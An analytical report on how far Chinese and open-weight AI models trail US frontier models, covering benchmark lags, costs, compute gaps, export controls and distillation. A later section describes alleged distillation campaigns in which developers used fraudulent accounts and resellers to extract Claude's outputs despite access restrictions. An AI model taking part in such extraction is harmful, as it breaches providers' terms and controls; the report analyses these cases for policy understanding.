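In July 2026 the argument turned to who would benefit from restrictions. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A day later, on 20 July, Amrith Ramkumar and Tina Li covered the closed developers' warnings for the Wall Street Journal in *Top American AI Execs Sound Alarm on Chinese Models*, which is on a Hoover Institution reading list. One OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

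The charge is economically plausible, since a cheap open model limits the prices closed developers can set. Nearly 200 US start-ups made a similar point as buyers, saying that restrictions could raise their costs and strengthen the large closed developers, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national system to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI then signed the industry letter. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that barring US businesses from using open models would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban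 that summer and decided against it.

Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The last two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his opposition to a ban doesn't settle what his motives are.

Supporters of open models also have commercial interests. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so companies that run open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, told her it would welcome the pressure on prices. The marginal-risk paper also had co-authors from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

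These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but a company can profit from an argument that is also correct. Both sides agree that nobody can recall published weights, but they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. That depends on facts such as how quickly hospitals install new defences and how many criminals can get past closed models' safeguards.

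The pre-release tests Amodei proposes could answer part of this question, but the same test could affect open and closed developers differently. If a model fails, a closed developer can add monitoring and ban accounts, while an open developer may have to keep its weights private. This difference would help closed developers commercially, but it would still be justified if publishing those particular weights was more dangerous.

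## How far open and Chinese models are behind

When Moonshot announced it in July 2026, Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind the US frontier on one widely used index and about five months behind on another. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Until then, US AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

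### Why one model has several lags

The blogger scaling01 measured K3's lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and Raschka measured it on a third.

| Index | K3's lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

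Two of the lags are ranges because K3's score fell between those of two US models. On the Epoch index, K3 scored above GPT-5.3 Codex, which was 5.3 months old, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months old. Raschka counts from the release of K3's weights, 11 days after the announcement, but those 11 days explain little of the difference.

The indexes differ mostly in what they test. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is very good, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The Epoch index gives more weight to hard problems such as those in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 therefore treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability. A company choosing a coding assistant may reasonably care more about everyday usefulness.

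Moonshot's choice of tests made K3 look even stronger. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the frontier in hacking.

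### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of general capability. A hard benchmark's curve starts to rise only at high capability, and where a curve is steep, a slightly more capable model scores much higher. A model's ECI is the capability level that best fits all its scores. GPT-5, for example, has an ECI of 150.

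In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months and about 7 points since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it estimated an average gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch calculated the four-month lag by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open models, because Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. That two-month difference is larger than the change between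 the two reports.

The 8-point gap supports the longer estimate. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have also lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

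Chinese and open models largely overlap, so the three-month difference between their average lags does not mean that Chinese models are three months behind open ones. The Chinese average lag is longer partly because it includes the period before mid-2024, when the best open models came from outside China, and partly because Epoch used a stricter rule, under which a Chinese model had to come within one point of a US model to count as its equal.

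### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, though still behind the leading US models (CAISI, 2025). In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro and estimated that it lagged by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). It performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months, since they showed V4 roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

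CAISI estimated the trend in US and Chinese capabilities from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions were not public.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
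| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

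V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all of them public tests of science or mathematics. It fell well behind on the hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated its score from a sample, and on the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. The mathematics tests barely distinguish these models any more, because all four models scored at least 90% on each.

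CAISI calculated the overall scores with a method that examiners developed for students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is a logistic function of the difference:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the question's difficulty. When two models answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on their abilities.

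On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4, so its odds on any task are about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance, and 58% of those on which V4 has a 10% chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be between 10 and 16.

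V4's abilities are uneven, and the formula behind its single score cannot represent a model that matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trails it badly in hacking. CAISI also gave the five subjects equal weight, so V4's one hacking test would count as much as its three mathematics tests together. For a buyer who needs a model for scientific calculations, V4 would be less than eight months behind.

#### What V4 cost to run

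CAISI compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found that was neither significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 cost less on five of the seven benchmarks where the two could be compared, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

V4's list price for new input was $1.74 per million tokens, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75. But its output cost less, at $3.48 compared with $4.50, and recently processed input cost only a fifth as much. V4 should therefore compare best on price for jobs that process the same text many times, as agents often do.

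CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts and doesn't show whether V4 is cheaper than a frontier model per finished task.

#### The objections to CAISI's result

Some developers rejected the evaluation. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the forum Hacker News where they called it a "hit piece" and objected to CAISI's choice of held-out benchmarks. Other developers posted tests in which V4 solved advanced academic problems as well as frontier models for much less money. Those tests are consistent with CAISI's own results, which put V4 close to the frontier in mathematics.

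CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on their results. It also ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was working properly.

If CAISI kept to that commitment, it can't have tried many tests and published only the ones on which V4 did badly. But benchmarks chosen in advance can still favour one side. CAISI built PortBench and the hacking benchmark itself, it belongs to a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't inspect questions that have to stay secret. The best evidence against such bias is that V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, and that gap is almost as large as the one on PortBench.

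### Public and private tests

The same pattern appears on benchmarks beyond CAISI's nine. In spring 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The gap at each benchmark score is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached the previous September, and each counted as a gap of 4.3 months.

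The most likely reason for the difference is tuning to known tests. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data by accident. Developers can also deliberately train on similar tasks, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily they can build exercises that closely mimic a public test. Suppose two models can each do 60% of new coding tasks, but training on such exercises raises one model's score on a public test to 75%. If frontier scores on that test rise by three points a month, that model looks five months more advanced than it is.

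Epoch AI also finds that open models do worse on private benchmarks. It thinks their developers may pursue public scores more aggressively than closed developers do, although closed developers can tune their models for these scores too. A company that gives away its weights has few other ways to show that its model is good.

Some biases in private tests make open models look worse. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers have sent ARC-AGI questions to closed models through the developers' APIs. Both could have raised closed models' scores. The lag may therefore be shorter than eight to ten months, but it is probably longer than four for work that doesn't resemble a well-known test.

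Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, rather than from their scores. It used data from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla fitted trends to these data and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months on this fit, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage tasks of about seven hours.

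### Catching up with an old model and with the newest one

All these lags measure how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now. A lag of four months doesn't mean that an open model will match today's best closed model in four months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, was 64 days because its weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days simply because 29 days had passed. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5.2.

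The lag is therefore smallest on release day. If an open developer releases a model every four months and each is two months behind when it comes out, the lag grows from two months to six before the next release, and averages four. This may explain part of the difference between Raschka's 64 days and Epoch's four months, since Epoch averages the lag over every day.

The distance from the newest model changes even faster. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), by the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), reports that before K3.1 Pro, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 12 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro cut the gap to three points. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists it at 55, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other US flagship models at 53. Fable 5.2 came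 out five days after K3.1 Pro's weights. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap back at 11 to 12 points.

A forward-looking lag requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the ECI in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. That was about twice K3's backward-looking lag on the same index. K3.1 Pro may already have beaten the forecast. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166, and scaling01 estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro is as close to Fable 5.1 on the ECI as on Raschka's index, a Chinese model passed Mythos Preview after only seven months. But K3 did worse on the ECI than on Artificial Analysis' indexes, and K3.1 Pro may have too.

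Percentages are harder to interpret than months or points. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. When both models score close to 100% on a test, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in reliability. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so V4 got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

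### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, make the best-documented case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the era of agents, which they date from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They say the time has halved with each era, as rivals work out the leader's methods faster.

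Cloutier and colleagues' result rests on only three eras and depends on which models and tests they chose. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models took six months to match it. For the reasoning era, Raschka's index shows R1 matching o1-preview after 130 days, about half as long as Cloutier and colleagues found. On Raschka's figures, the time open models took to catch up would not have halved. K3 outscored Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

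Mozilla's task lengths also suggest that open models are gaining. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months for AI models generally. If closed models improve that fast, open models are barely gaining on them.

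Other measures show a steady or growing gap. Epoch's figure for the average gap rose from three months to four. On public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown by spring 2026. CAISI finds that the US has tended to lead China by roughly eight months. scaling01's trend lines for the two countries cross in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

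The newest releases don't show a clear trend either. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind more than two years later. R1 and K3, which came between them, were 130 and 95 days behind. In the two months before K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models while US companies released a series of flagships. 佘 writes that people had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished.

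K3.1 Pro is also an exception among current open models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it overtook DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on the Intelligence Index. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in December. Ergo was then the best American open model, so Meta's Muse Spark Open must have scored lower, which implies it was at least 128 days behind when it was released in October. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led open models in hacking, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a lag of six to seven months there.

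These measurements suggest that the gap in months has stayed roughly steady. For general capability it is usually three to eight months, and it is shorter on public tests and in the weeks after a strong open release. K3.1 Pro shows that the gap can briefly shrink to two months on a favourable index, but one release isn't enough to establish a trend.

If progress speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months becomes a larger gap in capability. Fable 5 had an ECI of about 160 in June, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Fable 5.2 in November. The score rose about 14 points in five months, as much as the earlier trend produced in a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch revises its scores as it adds data. At the faster pace, a model four months behind would trail by about 11 points instead of five.

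### Models that outsiders can't test

Public comparisons begin when a developer releases a model, which may be months after training ends. For GPT-4, the gap between the end of training and release was 218 days, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before it released Fable 5. Anthropic gave its employees access to Mythos Preview on 24 February and extended access only to selected organisations in April. It released Fable 5, which is about as capable, to ordinary customers in June.

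Open developers also take time to release a model after training it, so the gap between when models finish training exceeds the gap between their releases only by the difference in these delays. Suppose a closed model is released 114 days after training, and the open model that later matches it is released 30 days after training. If their releases are 95 days apart, they finished training 179 days apart (95 + 114 − 30). scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by US companies could add about a month to the measured gap. Epoch AI likewise warns that its estimate may be too low because closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

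The lag between releases is still the right measure for analyzing prices. But when a developer uses an unreleased model in its own research, its lead over open rivals is probably longer than any public index shows.

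## Whether copying can make up for less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI examines how developers with about a tenth of the compute stay this close, and whether they could overtake the leaders.

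A rough calculation suggests that developers with less computing power should be further behind than they are. If the leaders' compute quadruples every year, a developer with a tenth as much has what the leaders had 20 months ago. If its methods are also 20 months old, its models should be about 20 months behind, but the measured lag is usually three to eight months.

One partial explanation is that a developer can put its scarce chips into one large training run and leave too little for other uses, as Moonshot did when it lacked the compute to serve K3's new subscribers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match US ones during 2025. That forecast was too early, but the report also argued that the more important US advantage was in total compute. Concentrating chips can't explain everything, however. Ho cites estimates that DeepSeek trained R1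 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative.

Ho considers three ways a developer with little compute can try to catch up: inventing better methods than its rivals, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps rivals with more compute. If a new method doubles what everyone gets out of their chips, a rival with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

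### Inventing better methods

A shortage of computing power can make researchers more inventive. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. It also simplified the later stages of training with group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same question. A developer with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

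But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, not on final training runs. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute the larger the training run, so they help rich developers most. Rich developers can also pay researchers more. Ho puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for purchasing power.

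Ho therefore thinks the richer developers probably invent faster. Google and OpenAI produced the modern transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute, and the first reasoning models. But money alone isn't enough. Amazon can afford far more compute than Moonshot, but its Ergo model was further behind the frontier at release than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

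### Copying methods

Ideas spread when researchers talk, change jobs or work out from public hints how a rival did something. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Academics built RoseTTAFold, an imitation of Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, within about seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used about half the compute. Several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method.

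A developer that copies an idea still has to train a new model with it. If that takes three months, the leaders have three months to make further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their need for research compute. The leaders can copy too, most easily from developers that publish their work.

For these reasons Ho doubts that copying methods can offset a tenfold gap in compute. But copying can still shorten the lag in months. If, in the earlier example, better methods also tripled what each unit of compute achieves every year, the leaders would advance as if their compute were growing twelvefold a year, and would gain a factor of ten in 11 months. A follower with a tenth of the compute and up-to-date methods would then be 11 months behind instead of 20. If the follower took three months to copy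 each method, it would be about 12 months behind.

The growth rates in this example are invented, but the reasoning holds for other rates. When the whole field moves fast, a developer with far less compute is only a fairly short time behind, though its models can still be much less capable.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation can shorten the lag further. A developer that wants to distill a rival's model, the "teacher", into its own model, the "student", goes through these steps:

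1. It collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

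L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token number t, and p is the probability the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to L. At 90% it adds only 0.1.

Researchers originally used the word distillation for training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one in the answer. If the teacher gives "river" 60% and "lake" 30%, a saved answer contains only one of those words. A developer copying a rival's closed model usually gets only the answers, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

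DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so this is one of the best-documented cases of distillation. The table gives the scores Ho reports for two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
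| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest did well on MATH but poorly on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers and guessing scores 25%. It scored only 8.8 points above guessing, compared with 46.5 for R1. Small models seem to learn a practised skill much more easily than broad knowledge.

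All this took about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. That much output from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $160,000 at Anthropic's prices. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, which would cost at most $4 million at the same price. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of building a frontier model.

#### How much compute it saves

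Distilling R1 seems to have cut the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Ho is suspicious of savings that vary so much between tests, and looks for evidence on broader ability. Ai2 used distillation as one part of training Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But GPT-5-mini does much worse than GPT-5 on some other tests.

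Ho concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. In the running example, a threefold reduction would cut the follower's lag from 11 months to just under six, which is within the measured range. On this account, Chinese developers can stay within months of the leaders by using current methods and some distillation, without needing a single technique that makes up for the whole gap.

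#### Why it can't replace reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks itself, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason and to carry out long tasks. A student that only imitates learns from examples of how its teacher works through a task. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it ends up in a situation those examples don't cover, and there are many chances to make such mistakes in a long task.

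Imitation is also unlikely to let a student model overtake its teacher. Lambert, whom Ho cites, thinks reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. So distillation gives a developer a better model to start from, but the developer must still build practice tasks with automatic scoring and pay for the compute its model needs to attempt them many times.

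### The accusations and the evidence

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token figures below use Ho's assumption of about 10,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
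| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | agent work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | agent coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

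These details are specific, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic published a summary without the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the case to argue for tighter export controls. Even if every figure is right, the three campaigns differ greatly in size. DeepSeek's campaign collected less than half as much text as the company needed to distill R1 into the Qwen models, so Claude's answers can't have been a large part of its training data. They may still have been useful, since DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a grade is valuable despite being short.

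The US government began making the same accusation in the summer. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

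According to The Decoder, K3's weakness at hacking indirectly supports the charge. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and the leading US models scored 76%. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about them. But K3 was also well behind on the hard mathematics of FrontierMath, which the filters don't block, so it may just be weaker at the hardest tasks. Fable had also been on sale for only about a month when Moonshot announced K3, which left time for a late stage of training but not much more.

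Researchers have also compared the words that different models overuse, and the results can suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on data from DeepSeek's. Text from all the popular models is now widespread on the web, so one model can pick up another's wording without deliberate distillation.

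The best public evidence that the practice is common comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. An earlier Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), drew on more than 80 papers and patents. But most of this work is much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic described, and it doesn't establish what went into the flagship models.

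Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models in their terms. US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

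The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation can't supply the reinforcement learning or the efficient designs that Chinese developers have published, and a severalfold saving doesn't make up for a tenfold gap. Distillation could still be the largest single factor for some companies. MiniMax is the most likely case of the three, based on Anthropic's figures.

### How large the compute gap is

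Chinese companies say little about their chips, so outsiders have to estimate. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the servers could use, then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, nearly all 910Cs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

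Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even its upper bound is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one. The gap between the chipmakers is larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests because they also use Nvidia chips, some of which they rent abroad.

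### What export controls do

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and hold back Huawei's own production. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and has to use older manufacturing processes. An Epoch AI study of Huawei's plans projects that Nvidia's lead in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

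*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China despite the export controls. The four buildings at Horinger can power 286 megawatts of servers, so this would be equivalent to about five such sites with better chips.

SemiAnalysis reports that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they go first. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia provide stronger evidence because they averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. SemiAnalysis sells data on this trade, and the total relies partly on private sources.

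Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which the rules long allowed. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop this, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says the rule makes data centres check who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

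Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. The reinforcement learning that usually follows does require them. But training on 4 billion tokens of saved answers takes little computing power, so chip controls won't prevent it.

### Running models on Chinese chips

In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This helps even if DeepSeek keeps training on Nvidia chips, because serving users on Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips for research. DeepSeek also published its inference code for Ascend chips, which made it easier for other companies to run their models on Ascend chips too.

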